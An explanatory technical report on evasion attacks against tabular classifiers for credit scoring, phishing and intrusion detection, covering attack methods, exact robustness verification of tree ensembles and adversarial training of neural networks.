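# Defending tabular classifiers against evasion attacks: adversarial training, robust trees and robustness across model families

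## What is an evasion attack on a tabular model, and what would a defence have to do?

Tabular data have one row for each loan application, web address or patient, for example, and one named column for each recorded attribute, or feature. A classifier trained on such rows assigns each new row to a class, such as "will repay" or "will default". Banks, security teams and hospitals use these classifiers to make or support decisions. In an evasion attack, someone changes a row at prediction time, after training, so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. The altered row is called an adversarial example. Researchers first studied the problem on images, and several concepts that are simple for images have to be redefined for tables.

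Take an applicant who asks for $10,000 over 36 months at 1% interest a month. The monthly instalment I follows from the amount L, the rate R and the term T by a formula that Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, use as a rule for valid loan data:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

Here the instalment is about $332. Suppose the lender's classifier predicts default. The applicant tries again with $9,800, and the classifier now predicts repayment, although the risk of default has hardly changed. The second row is an adversarial example. The amount is a mutable feature, meaning one the attacker can change, while the lender sets the rate. The instalment must also fall, to about $325.50, because a row with the new amount and the old instalment describes no possible loan. Such a rule is called a domain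 constraint. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change to the amount that still counts as small.

### How a table differs from an image

Unlike the pixels of an image, the columns of a table measure different things on different scales. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes a bank's loan file in which marital status and employment type are categories, income is a number with a skewed distribution, and the entry for previous loans may be missing. Some columns can't be changed by anyone. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, lists blood group and date of birth as examples. Other columns depend on the rest, as total debt depends on mortgage and card debt, so changing one means changing another. A lender may also compute columns that the applicant never sees. In *Tabular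 Bench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) imagine a monitoring system that quarantines any row that breaks a rule and returns a rejection.

The hardest difference to handle is what counts as a "small" change. A change to an image is small if a viewer cannot see it, because the viewer will then give both pictures the same label. Tables have no equivalent test. A fraudster who changes a payment from 100 euros to 101 has altered nothing of substance. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" also alters only one column, but as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, the lender would then be right to refuse the loan, so a classifier that ignored the change would be wrong rather than robust. Researchers have proposed several measures of how noticeable a change to a row is, but Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, observed that nobody had compared them with human judgement,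 and used an ordinary geometric distance instead.

### How the three model families predict

A decision tree sends a row from its root to one of its leaves. Each internal node compares one feature with a threshold (is the loan amount below $9,900?), and the leaf holds the prediction. A tree ensemble combines the predictions of many trees. Random forests average them or take a vote, while boosted trees such as XGBoost add them up. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) writes the general case as the sum of the values of the leaves that the row reaches, one per tree, and the sign of the sum gives the class.

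The output of such a model, plotted against the loan amount, is a staircase. Lowering the amount from $10,000 to $9,950 changes nothing, but lowering it below $9,900 makes the output jump. The gradient, meaning the slope of the output with respect to each input, is therefore zero on every step and undefined at the edges.

A neural network passes the row through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and is differentiable almost everywhere. The gradient of the loss (the number that measures how wrong a prediction is) therefore gives the direction in which a small change to all the features increases the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes repeated small steps using this gradient and moves the row back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. The tabular networks that recur in this literature are TabTransformer and TabNet, which use attention; STG,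 which learns which features to keep; RLN, which learns how strongly to regularise its weights; and VIME, which learns partly from unlabelled rows.

Tabular foundation models, of which TabPFN and TabICL are the best known, are also neural networks, but nobody needs to train them on the table in question. Their makers pre-train them on large numbers of synthetic tables. At prediction time the user supplies labelled rows as context together with the new row, called the query, and the model predicts the query's label without changing its weights. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report by the company that makes TabPFN, sets out the last step of classification. Leaving aside an average over several parallel copies of the calculation, it is

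p(x) = α₁(x)·y₁ + α₂(x)·y₂ + … + α_N(x)·y_N

where y₁ to y_N are the labels of the context rows and the weights α, which sum to one, are larger for context rows whose internal representation resembles that of the query. This is a soft form of nearest-neighbour voting. The weights shift smoothly as the query row moves, so a gradient exists here as well. Prior Labs report that over the past year foundation models have displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks of small to medium size, which makes their robustness a practical matter.

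Only the two neural families have gradients worth following, but trees can be attacked without them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, fooled boosted trees with very small changes, using an attack that needs no gradient of the model's output. Kantchelian and colleagues encoded an entire ensemble as an optimisation problem, with variables for the thresholds a row passes and the leaf it reaches in each tree; a solver then returns the smallest change that flips the class. The lack of gradients also limits defences. Those for neural networks rely on gradient-based training, so, as Chen and colleagues note, none of them carries over directly to trees. Attacks that estimate a gradient by nudging each feature also have trouble with trees. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that inside a leaf of XGBoost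 the estimates are close to zero and the attack moves more or less at random.

### What the attacker knows and may change

A threat model states what the attacker knows, which features the attacker can change, and by how much. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) specifies that for a foundation model this includes the context rows as well as the weights. In a black-box attack the attacker sees only the model's outputs, either scores or bare labels. They can query the target repeatedly, or build adversarial examples on a surrogate model and hope that they transfer to the target. Grey-box attackers have a level of access between these two.

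In this report, a "white-box" attack is one where the attacker has full knowledge of the model, with or without gradients. Rajhans and Khawarev instead define the term by access to gradients. Under their definition, no attack on a tree ensemble would be white-box, even though the solver of Kantchelian and colleagues needs every threshold and every leaf value.

For foundation models, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evasion, in which the attacker controls only the query row, from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the context rows.

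The budget requires a distance measure, and most studies use one of four norms. Suppose an attacker changes three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.3, −0.4 and 0.

| Norm | What it measures | Value in the example | Kind of change it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of features changed | 2 | Few features, by any amount |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | Few features, by limited amounts |
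| L2 | Square root of the summed squares | 0.5 | Small changes, less concentrated |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.4 | Very small changes to many features |

All of these depend on how the analyst has scaled the columns, so two values of ε can't be meaningfully compared without knowing their scales. Rajhans and Khawarev let each feature change by up to 0.3 standard deviations, while Chen and colleagues scale each feature from 0 to 1. If incomes in a table have a standard deviation of $40,000 and range from zero to $1 million, an L∞ budget of 0.3 permits a shift of $12,000 on the first scale and $300,000 on the second.

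Categorical features also complicate the distance limit. The usual encoding, one-hot, gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Switching category changes two entries by 1 each, an L2 distance of about 1.41. Simonetto and colleagues choose L2 because it suits both numerical and categorical features, and they set the limit, ε, at 0.5. But if one-hot entries stay at 0 and 1, any change of category exceeds that limit.

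Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, measure changes to numerical columns by Euclidean distance and changes to categorical columns by the number of changed entries. They discount adversarial examples that lie beyond a threshold. The threshold is loose, though, because it includes an allowance of two changed entries for every categorical feature, which is enough to switch all of them.

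Attacks can also be measured by effort instead of distance. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, score each edit to a phishing site by the time it takes. A step the operator can complete within a day counts as one unit, and one that needs weeks of outside activity, such as building up web traffic, counts as four. On a dataset of 30 website features, the median effort needed for evasion was two units for logistic regression, random forests and two kinds of boosted trees. That result depends on how the edits are scored, but it suggests that the choice of features can matter more than the choice of model.

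Domain constraints restrict the attacker further. Simonetto and colleagues distinguish immutability (features the attacker cannot change), boundaries (least and greatest values), types (continuous, discrete or categorical) and relationships between features. Writing Ω for the full set of constraints, the changes δ open to an attacker who starts from row x are

Δ(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ satisfies Ω }

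Studies that leave out Ω test a weaker claim. Nassiri and colleagues, for example, let their attacker alter every feature of a network-traffic record. They say that they measure the model's vulnerability and do not show that anyone could send such traffic.

### Three datasets that recur

Much of the evidence rests on three public datasets for which Simonetto and colleagues wrote out the constraints.

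| Dataset | Task | Rows | Features | Constraints | Class under attack (share of rows) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | Credit scoring | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | Loans not repaid (20%) |
| URL | Phishing detection | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | Phishing addresses (50%) |
| WIDS | Survival in intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | Patients who died (8.6%) |

LCLD derives from the records of Lending Club, an American lender. Every row is a loan that Lending Club approved, and the label records whether the borrower repaid it or the lender wrote it off, although papers often describe the two classes as accepted and rejected applications. An attacker cannot change the 19 features under the lender's control, and the constraints include the instalment formula. Counts differ a little between descriptions. The benchmark's appendix lists ten relationships and, after one-hot encoding, 47 inputs for LCLD, and 30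 constraints for WIDS.

Some URL features come from the address, such as its length and number of slashes, and others come from outside services, such as page rank. Seven of the URL constraints are inequalities (for example, the hostname cannot be longer than the whole address) and seven are if-then rules (for example, an address that contains "http" must contain a slash). WIDS holds medical measurements. An attacker would have little obvious reason to make a dying patient look safe, so results on WIDS are better evidence of a model's stability than of its security.

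### What a defence has to achieve

Ordinary training looks for a model whose average loss is low on the rows as they stand. A defender wants the loss to be low at the worst point that the attacker can reach from each row:

minimise over models f: the average over rows (x, y) of the maximum, over δ in Δ(x), of loss( f(x + δ), y )

The inner maximum is the attacker's best allowed move, and the outer minimum selects a model for which even that move does little damage. Chen and colleagues credit the formal statement to Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018 for neural networks. The outer step adjusts weights in a network and chooses features and thresholds in a tree. Using this objective also means assuming that the true label stays the same throughout Δ(x). As the employment example shows, whether that holds for tabular data depends on the budget, and a badly chosen budget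 trains the model not to respond to changes that should affect its prediction.

Researchers usually cannot compute the inner maximum exactly, so they run an attack and measure robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Simonetto and colleagues attack only rows of the class that an attacker would want to escape. They count rows that the model already got wrong as errors, and count an attack as failed if it produces an invalid row. On LCLD, TabTransformer with ordinary training identified 69.5% of the bad loans without an attack and 7.9% under CAA, an attack that respects the constraints. Djilani and colleagues use the same one-class measure and note that it amounts to recall, the share of a class that a model detects. A model that labelled every applicant a bad risk would score 100%, so interpreting the score also requires the model's performance on the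 other class.

Robust accuracy is also only an upper limit on the true value, since a stronger attack may succeed where the first one failed. Certified accuracy is a lower limit. It counts only the inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which someone has proved that no allowed change causes an error. The solver of Kantchelian and colleagues can supply such proofs for tree ensembles by finding the smallest change that flips a correct prediction. If that change is larger than ε, the row is safe. They also show that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every ensemble. A proof that covers every point within distance ε also covers the valid rows among them, but such a proof is impossible for some safe inputs because the only misclassified points near them could never occur.

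## How can one tell whether a defended model is robust?

A tester can attack the model, which gives an upper bound on its robust accuracy, or try to prove that no attack will work, which gives a lower bound. The two bounds can be far apart.

In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto and colleagues tested TabNet on CTU, a dataset of traffic from a university network with 756 features and 360 constraints. The attacker wants botnet traffic to pass as legitimate. Without an attack, TabNet detected 96.1% of the botnet rows. It detected the same share under a gradient attack but none under a genetic search with the same budget. On the same data, RLN detected 94.0% when the genetic search ran for 100 generations, less than 40% at 200 generations and none at 1,000.

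The scores alone can sometimes show that an attack missed adversarial examples. A budget of ε = 5 permits every change that ε = 1 permits, so true robust accuracy cannot rise when the budget grows. Yet STG on LCLD scored 38.5% at ε = 1 and 48.9% at ε = 5. At least ten percentage points of the ε = 5 score therefore come from rows that the attack could have flipped but didn't.

### CAPGD, MOEVA and CAA

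The gradient attack in these tests is CAPGD, short for constrained adaptive projected gradient descent. Like ordinary PGD it takes repeated steps uphill, but the quantity it increases is

loss(h(x), y) − the sum of the penalties for broken constraints

where h(x) is the model's output for row x and y is the true label. The penalty for a constraint is zero when the row obeys it and grows with the size of the violation. If a hostname has become longer than the whole web address, for instance, the excess length counts against the row. After each step CAPGD moves the row back within the budget and then repairs it, by recomputing any feature that a constraint defines through the others. On a loan application it would reset the monthly instalment to match the new amount.

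The word "adaptive" refers to the step size. CAPGD begins with steps of 2ε and halves them at set checkpoints if the loss has risen in fewer than three quarters of the recent steps, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. Each step also keeps part of the previous direction. The attack runs for ten iterations from two starting points, the original row and a random point within the budget. These details have large effects. CPGD, an earlier attack by the same group, had the penalties but shrank its steps on a fixed schedule. CPGD left detection of bad loans at 68.3% against RLN on LCLD, the same as with no attack, while CAPGD cut it to 0.2%.

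MOEVA is the genetic search. It keeps a population of altered versions of a row, combines and mutates them, and selects jointly for a wrong prediction, a small change and few broken constraints. In the standard setting it produces 100 offspring in each of 100 generations. Because it uses only the model's outputs, it also works on trees. CAA runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA on the rows that CAPGD failed to flip. This saves time: for TabTransformer on URL, CAA takes 17 seconds and MOEVA alone takes 75. CAA also catches more rows, since each attack flips some that the other misses. In a comparison that also included a graph search called BF\*, CAPGD alone flipped 477 rows and MOEVA alone flipped 953.

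CAA matched or beat every other attack in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was STG on LCLD, where BF\* lowered accuracy to 53.0% and CAA to 53.6%. The difference is small, but it confirms that accuracy under CAA is also an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy.

### Attacks that ignore the constraints

For their benchmark, *Tabular Bench*, Simonetto and colleagues tested each network twice, once with an attack that accounts for the domain constraints and once with an attack that does not. The table shows the share of the attacked class that some of the networks with ordinary training still classified correctly.

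| Model and dataset | No attack | Attack ignoring constraints | CAA with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer, LCLD | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| STG, LCLD | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| RLN, URL | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| STG, URL | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| TabNet, CTU | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |

An attack that ignores the constraints has more choices, but it appears to do less damage because the scoring counts every invalid row as a failed attack. Such an attack makes whatever changes raise the loss fastest, and most of the resulting rows are invalid. On LCLD, almost none of its successes counted. Breaking one equation is enough to make a row invalid, and almost any change to the loan amount breaks the instalment formula.

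A tester who relied on the unconstrained attack would also choose the wrong model. On URL, RLN appears far more robust than STG under that attack (90.1% against 59.6%) but is far less robust under CAA (10.8% against 58.0%).

Across the networks with ordinary training on LCLD, the correlation between robustness scores with and without constraints on the attack is 0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero. The attack without constraints changes almost nothing on LCLD, so its score is just the model's accuracy on unaltered rows, and that accuracy correlates with constrained robustness at the same 0.15. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the two robustness scores are unrelated under ordinary training, but they report a correlation of 0.62 on WIDS. After adversarial training, the correlation rises to 0.76 on LCLD and 0.91 on WIDS, so an attack without constraints is least informative about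 the undefended models that serve as the baseline for judging a defence.

Other studies let the attacker break the constraints and count the resulting rows as successful attacks. This can make a model look less robust than it would be against an attacker who has to produce a real loan application or website.

### Why a gradient estimate fails on trees

An attack can also fail because its method of search does not suit the model. Rajhans and Khawarev compared three black-box attacks on tree ensembles in July 2026. They summarise each result in a Robustness Index:

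RI = (1/ε_max) · ∫ Acc(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 to ε_max

Acc(ε) is the model's accuracy under attack at budget ε, so the index is the average accuracy as the budget grows from zero to its maximum, here 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The integral is approximated from ten budgets. The average includes very small budgets, at which most models do well. A model whose accuracy fell in a straight line from 100% to zero would still have an index of 0.5. Unlike the robust accuracy in the table above, the index covers both classes.

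Their phishing dataset has 10,000 websites and 48 features and is separate from URL. UNSW-NB15 contains records of normal and hostile network traffic.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy, no attack | RI under ZOO | RI under HopSkipJump | RI under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, phishing | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Random forest, phishing | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| XGBoost, UNSW-NB15 | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
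| Random forest, UNSW-NB15 | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |

ZOO estimates the gradient by nudging each feature in turn and dividing the change in the loss by the size of the nudge. On the flat steps of a tree ensemble, most nudges change nothing. If a loan model's decision switches at $9,900, moving a request from $10,000 to $9,999 gives an estimated slope of zero, although the edge is only $100 away. Square Attack makes substantial random changes within the budget and keeps those that raise the loss, so it can jump over an edge without estimating a slope. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted label and searches for the boundary between the classes. A random forest averages many trees, so its steps are smaller and more frequent, and ZOO's estimates are more informative.

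More computation did not help ZOO against XGBoost on the phishing data. The index stayed the same when Rajhans and Khawarev raised the number of steps from 20 to 200, and when they let ZOO probe all the features instead of 12% of them. Even in the main comparison, ZOO used 980 queries per row at each budget, while Square Attack used 150.

The choice of attack changes which model one would pick. On phishing data, XGBoost looks safer than the random forest under ZOO but much weaker under Square Attack. The choice can also change how effective a defence appears. After retraining on Square Attack examples, XGBoost resisted Square Attack much better but scored slightly worse under ZOO.

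Although neural networks have real gradients, a badly set attack can still make them look more robust than they are. FGSM, the simplest gradient attack, takes one step of size ε for every feature. PGD takes many smaller steps and should be at least as strong. On UNSW-NB15, however, a small network had an index of 0.713 under FGSM and 0.761 under PGD with ten steps of 0.01. With steps of 0.05, the index under PGD fell to 0.679, below the FGSM figure. The main reason is that ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.10, a third of the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarev attribute the result to the way PGD moves the row back within the budget, and they wrongly treat ten steps of 0.01 as enough to cover 0.30. Their remedy is still sound. They recommend a step of ε divided by the number of steps, recalculated for each budget, which lets PGD reach the edge of the budget.

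The figures in the table come from single runs on 300 test rows, or 120 for HopSkipJump, but the difference between ZOO and Square Attack persisted across repeated runs. Over five random seeds, it averaged 0.575 on phishing, with a standard deviation of 0.029, and it was above 0.53 on all four datasets in the study.

The missing constraints are a more serious limit, because the attack can change each feature independently and by fractional amounts. Rajhans and Khawarev describe the phishing features as binary or ternary. A yes/no column has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the largest allowed change turns a 0 into at most 0.15, a value that no website can have. The index of 0.362 is an upper bound on how well XGBoost does when the attacker can use every point in the box. It could overestimate or underestimate how well XGBoost would do against someone who builds real phishing sites.

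### Checking trees exactly

A tree gives the same output everywhere within a leaf. This defeats the ZOO attack, but it also makes robustness provable, because a tester needs to examine only a finite number of regions.

Robustness is easy to check for a single tree. Each leaf corresponds to a box with a lower and an upper limit on each feature, and under an L∞ budget the rows the attacker can reach also form a box. The tester walks down from the root and follows both branches whenever the attacker can reach both sides of the threshold. The row is safe exactly when every leaf reached this way gives the right class. This takes time at most proportional to the size of the tree. The smallest successful change is the shortest distance from the row to any leaf of the wrong class.

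This reasoning doesn't work when a model has several trees, because the attacker has to send the same row through all of them. Suppose a lender adds the outputs of two trees that both use the loan amount, and a positive sum means "will repay".

| Amount requested | Tree A | Tree B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $8,000 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| $8,000 to $9,900 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| $9,900 to $10,200 | −1 | −3 | −4 |
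| $10,200 and above | −1 | −1 | −2 |

An applicant asks for $10,000, gets a score of −4 and may change the amount by up to $1,000. Tree A's highest score is +2, when the applicant asks for less, and Tree B's is −1, when the applicant asks for more. Adding these gives +1, which suggests that the model is open to evasion. But no single amount produces both scores. The highest total for any amount between $9,000 and $11,000 is −1, so the prediction is safe.

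The problem is NP-complete because it requires finding the combinations that can really occur. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this hardness with a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C". They create one feature per variable, which counts as true above 0.5, and one tree per clause. A tree outputs 1 if its clause is true and minus the total number of clauses if it is false. With 13 clauses, a single false one contributes −13 and the other twelve at most +12, so the sum is positive only when every clause is true. Any method that could always quickly find an input with a positive sum would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists. The proof does not involve distance, so choosing another norm does not make the problem easier.

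This describes the worst case, and ensembles trained on real data may be much easier. Kantchelian and colleagues give their solver a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the two trees above, the program has the following parts.

The predicate variables record which thresholds the new amount falls below. Let p₁, p₂ and p₃ be 1 if the amount is below $8,000, $9,900 and $10,200 respectively, and 0 otherwise. An amount below $8,000 is also below $9,900, so the program needs the constraint

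p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃

The leaf variables record where the row ends up. Tree A has a₁ (below $9,900) and a₂, and Tree B has b₁, b₂ and b₃ in order of rising amount. Exactly one leaf per tree is active:

a₁ + a₂ = 1 and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 1

Further constraints tie the leaves to the thresholds. Tree A has one question, so a₁ = p₂ = 1 − a₂. Suppose Tree B asks first whether the amount is below $10,200, and if so whether it is below $8,000. Its root gives b₁ + b₂ = p₃ = 1 − b₃, and its lower node gives b₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − b₂. The lower node needs inequalities because a row may not reach it. The leaf variables can be declared as continuous between 0 and 1, because the other constraints force them to 0 or 1. The solver then has fewer whole-number variables and so fewer cases to split.

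One more line demands that the prediction change:

2a₁ − a₂ − b₁ − 3b₂ − b₃ ≥ 0

The last part is the distance, which the solver minimises. For a request of $10,000 it is

200 − 200p₃ + 100p₂ + 1,900p₁

For an amount above $10,200, all three variables are 0 and the distance is $200. Between $9,900 and $10,200, only p₃ is 1 and the distance is 0. Below $8,000, all three are 1 and the distance is $2,000. With more features, the L1 distance is a sum of such expressions, and the L0 and L2 distances differ only in their weights. For L∞, the program has one extra variable that must be at least as large as the change in every feature, and the solver minimizes that variable.

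In the example, the only solution has p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = a₁ = b₁ = 1, at a distance of $2,000. The applicant must ask for less than $8,000 to change the decision, and any change smaller than $2,000 is certified as harmless.

The solver can take a very long time on large ensembles. In a second 2019 paper, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Hongge Chen, Huan Zhang and colleagues look for a lower bound that is quicker to compute. They draw a graph with one node for each leaf that the attacker can reach, and connect two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. In the example, Tree A's leaf for amounts below $9,900 is not connected to Tree B's leaf for $10,200 and above. A clique is a set of nodes that are all connected to one another. If every pair of boxes in a set overlaps, all the boxes in the set share a point. A clique with one leaf from each tree is therefore a combination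 that some row produces, and the most damaging such clique gives the exact worst case.

Listing all the cliques can again take exponential time, so Chen and colleagues divide the trees into small groups and list the cliques within each group. They merge each clique into a new leaf, whose box is the overlap of the clique's boxes and whose value is the sum of their values, then repeat this on groups of groups. When they stop, they add up the worst value from each remaining group to get a bound. Those values may belong to boxes that do not overlap, as in the sum of +1 above, so the bound can fail to certify a safe row, but it never certifies an unsafe one. More rounds of merging tighten the bound. On forests and boosted trees from ten datasets, the method was hundreds of times faster than the mixed-integer program.

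### Certified intrusion detectors

Zaro (November 2026) applied the exact program to network security in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. The study trained detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public benchmark of benign and malicious network flows, each of which summarizes one connection with 82 numerical features. The detectors include a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model of 300 trees, neither of them hardened.

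The attacker may change 42 of the 82 features. These mainly describe what the attacker's own machine sends and when: packet counts and sizes, timing, duration, and some totals for the whole flow. The other 40 features, which include the server's responses, the protocol and the connection's control flags, stay fixed. Whole-number features must stay whole, and a minimum cannot exceed the corresponding mean or maximum.

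Zaro measures ε after taking a logarithm of each feature (adjusted to handle zero and negative values) and dividing by the standard deviation. A step of ε therefore multiplies 1 + |x| by exp(εσ), where x is the feature's original value and σ is its standard deviation on the log scale. The median factor across the 42 features is 1.9 at ε = 0.2 and 5.0 at ε = 0.5. Zaro treats the larger budget as a stress test, not as a realistic attacker.

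For a fixed budget, Zaro uses the solver to check whether any point in the box escapes detection, and certifies the flow if none does. This check does not require minimising the distance. The test covered up to 200 flows from each of six attack families, in five runs with different random seeds.

| Certified detection | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2, at least | 99.8% | 100.0% |
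| ε = 0.2, at most | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| ε = 0.5, at least | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| ε = 0.5, at most | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The range comes from 49 cases, out of about 20,000, that the solver left undecided, either because time ran out or because its solution did not fool the real model. The solver also found 55 genuine evasions. The upper and lower bounds are therefore nearly equal, which is rare in this field. However, a heuristic search that Zaro wrote for trees reduced XGBoost to 99.2% at ε = 0.5, a tenth of a point below the certified minimum. No attack can do that on the same flows under the same rules, so the two tests must have differed slightly.

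Between 74% and 93% of the altered flows that Zaro's heuristic attacks produced broke arithmetic identities, such as the rule that bytes per second equals total bytes divided by duration. Zaro repeated most of these attacks with the identities recomputed after every step, and detection hardly changed. For XGBoost at ε = 0.5 under a black-box search called SimBA, it went from 99.3% to 99.4%. The certificates apply whether or not the altered flows are consistent, because they cover the whole box.

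Two neural detectors in the study have attack results but no such proofs. At ε = 0.5, SimBA, which does not use gradients, reduced a convolutional network's detection rate to 18.7%, while PGD with full access to the gradients reduced it to 22.0%. A gradient-free attack is therefore worth running even on a differentiable model.

Rajhans and Khawarev addressed a different question, so their results do not necessarily contradict these certificates, though they seem to. Their random forest on UNSW-NB15, also a network-traffic dataset, fell to an index of 0.184.

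| | Rajhans and Khawarev | Zaro |
|---|---|---|
| Features open to the attacker | All | 42 of 82 |
| Unit of ε | Standard deviations of the raw values | Standard deviations of the logarithms |
| Largest ε | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Rows in the score | Both classes | Attacks only |
| Method | Heuristic attacks | Exact solver, plus heuristic attacks |

Perhaps the most important factor is what the attacker controls. On UNSW-NB15 the attack can shift every feature, including the numerical codes for protocol and connection state. Zaro suggests that the certified trees stay robust because many of their splits use features the attacker cannot change, but notes that nobody has checked this explanation.

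The two values of ε are on different scales, so the smaller one can allow a much larger change when a flow is small and the data are skewed. Suppose a flow carries 500 bytes, and the byte counts in the dataset have a standard deviation of 100,000 because a few flows are enormous. A budget of 0.3 raw standard deviations lets the attacker add 30,000 bytes, while a budget of a factor of five lets the attacker raise the total to only about 2,500.

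Zaro also sets each detector's threshold so that 1% of benign flows raise a false alarm. An attack flow escapes only if it scores below that threshold, which can be far lower than the usual 0.5. Zaro does not count benign rows that become false alarms, whereas Rajhans and Khawarev count them as errors.

Both results can therefore be correct. Square Attack produced rows that fool its targets, and the solver proved that almost no such rows exist in a different box around different data. Neither study varies these conditions one at a time, so it is unknown how much each one contributes to the difference.

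A certificate also covers only the neighbourhood of attacks that the model has seen. Zaro removed a whole attack family from the training data and tested on it. On average over the six families, the random forest detected 76.2% of the flows and XGBoost detected 40.2%, although XGBoost had a slightly better certificate.

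## How well does adversarial training protect neural networks on tables?

Adversarial training alters rows to fool a network while it is learning and trains it on those rows with the correct labels. It is the most common defence for tabular models, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found it, or a variant of it, in 18 of the studies they reviewed. It works very well on some networks. Under attack by CAA, TabTransformer detected 7.9% of bad loans after ordinary training and 70.3% after adversarial training. However, TabNet stopped flagging any loans after adversarial training on the same data.

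### One training step

The usual form of the method comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who worked on images. They minimise the worst-case loss defined earlier by alternating between its two halves, the attacker's inner problem and the defender's outer one. For each batch of rows, training does the following:

1. Attack the batch. With the weights held fixed, PGD moves each row uphill on the loss for a few steps and keeps it within the budget.
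2. Compute the loss on the altered rows, using their original labels.
3. Update the weights in the direction that lowers this loss, treating the attacker's changes as constants.

The next batch faces a new attack against the new weights, so the network cannot simply memorise a fixed set of altered rows.

Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes eleven forward and backward passes through the network per update, instead of one. *DeepTrust* (2025), a study of Android malware detection, reduces this computation by adapting a faster method by Shafahi and colleagues to tables of zeros and ones. Small steps along the gradient have no meaning in such tables, so the perturbation builds up by flipping features between zero and one.

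PGD does not necessarily find the true maximum in step 1. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it reached many different local maxima with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. Even if they are right, this may not be enough on tables, where a genetic search can succeed after a gradient attack has failed, as it did against TabNet on CTU.

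### The inner step for a linear model

For a linear model, one can solve the inner problem by hand. Suppose the score is 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, with both features in standard deviations from their means, and a positive score is correct. The row (0.2, 0.4) scores 0.6. An L∞ attacker with ε = 0.3 lowers both features by 0.3, because both weights are positive, and the score falls by 0.3 × (2 + 0.5) = 0.75, to −0.15. For any weights w,

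lowest score = original score − ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

so the attacker gains ε times the L1 norm of the weights. Under an L2 budget the loss of score is ε times their L2 norm, which is 0.62 here, and the row only just crosses the boundary.

The next table follows one update on this row, with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), and a learning rate of 1.

| Training | Row used | Loss | New weights | New score | New worst-case score |
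|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.44 | (2.07, 0.64) | 0.67 | −0.143 |
| Adversarial | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.77 | (1.95, 0.55) | 0.61 | −0.139 |

Ordinary training raises both weights because both features are positive and the row belongs to the positive class. Adversarial training lowers the first weight because the attacker can push that feature below zero, where it counts as evidence for the wrong class. It still raises the second weight, since that feature stays positive even after the attack.

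One training step makes little difference, but over many steps the model relies less on features that an attacker can easily exploit. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) say this is why adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered rows, because the model can no longer make full use of some informative features.

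### TRADES: putting a price on stability

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made this cost adjustable. They split the error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of rows that the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

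minimise over f: the average of L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · the maximum, over x′ within ε of x, of L(f(x), f(x′))

The term L(f(x), y) is the ordinary loss on the unaltered row. The other term compares the model's output before and after the attack and does not use the true label, so it rewards stability whether or not the prediction is right. The attack has to start slightly away from x, because at x the two outputs are equal and the gradient is zero.

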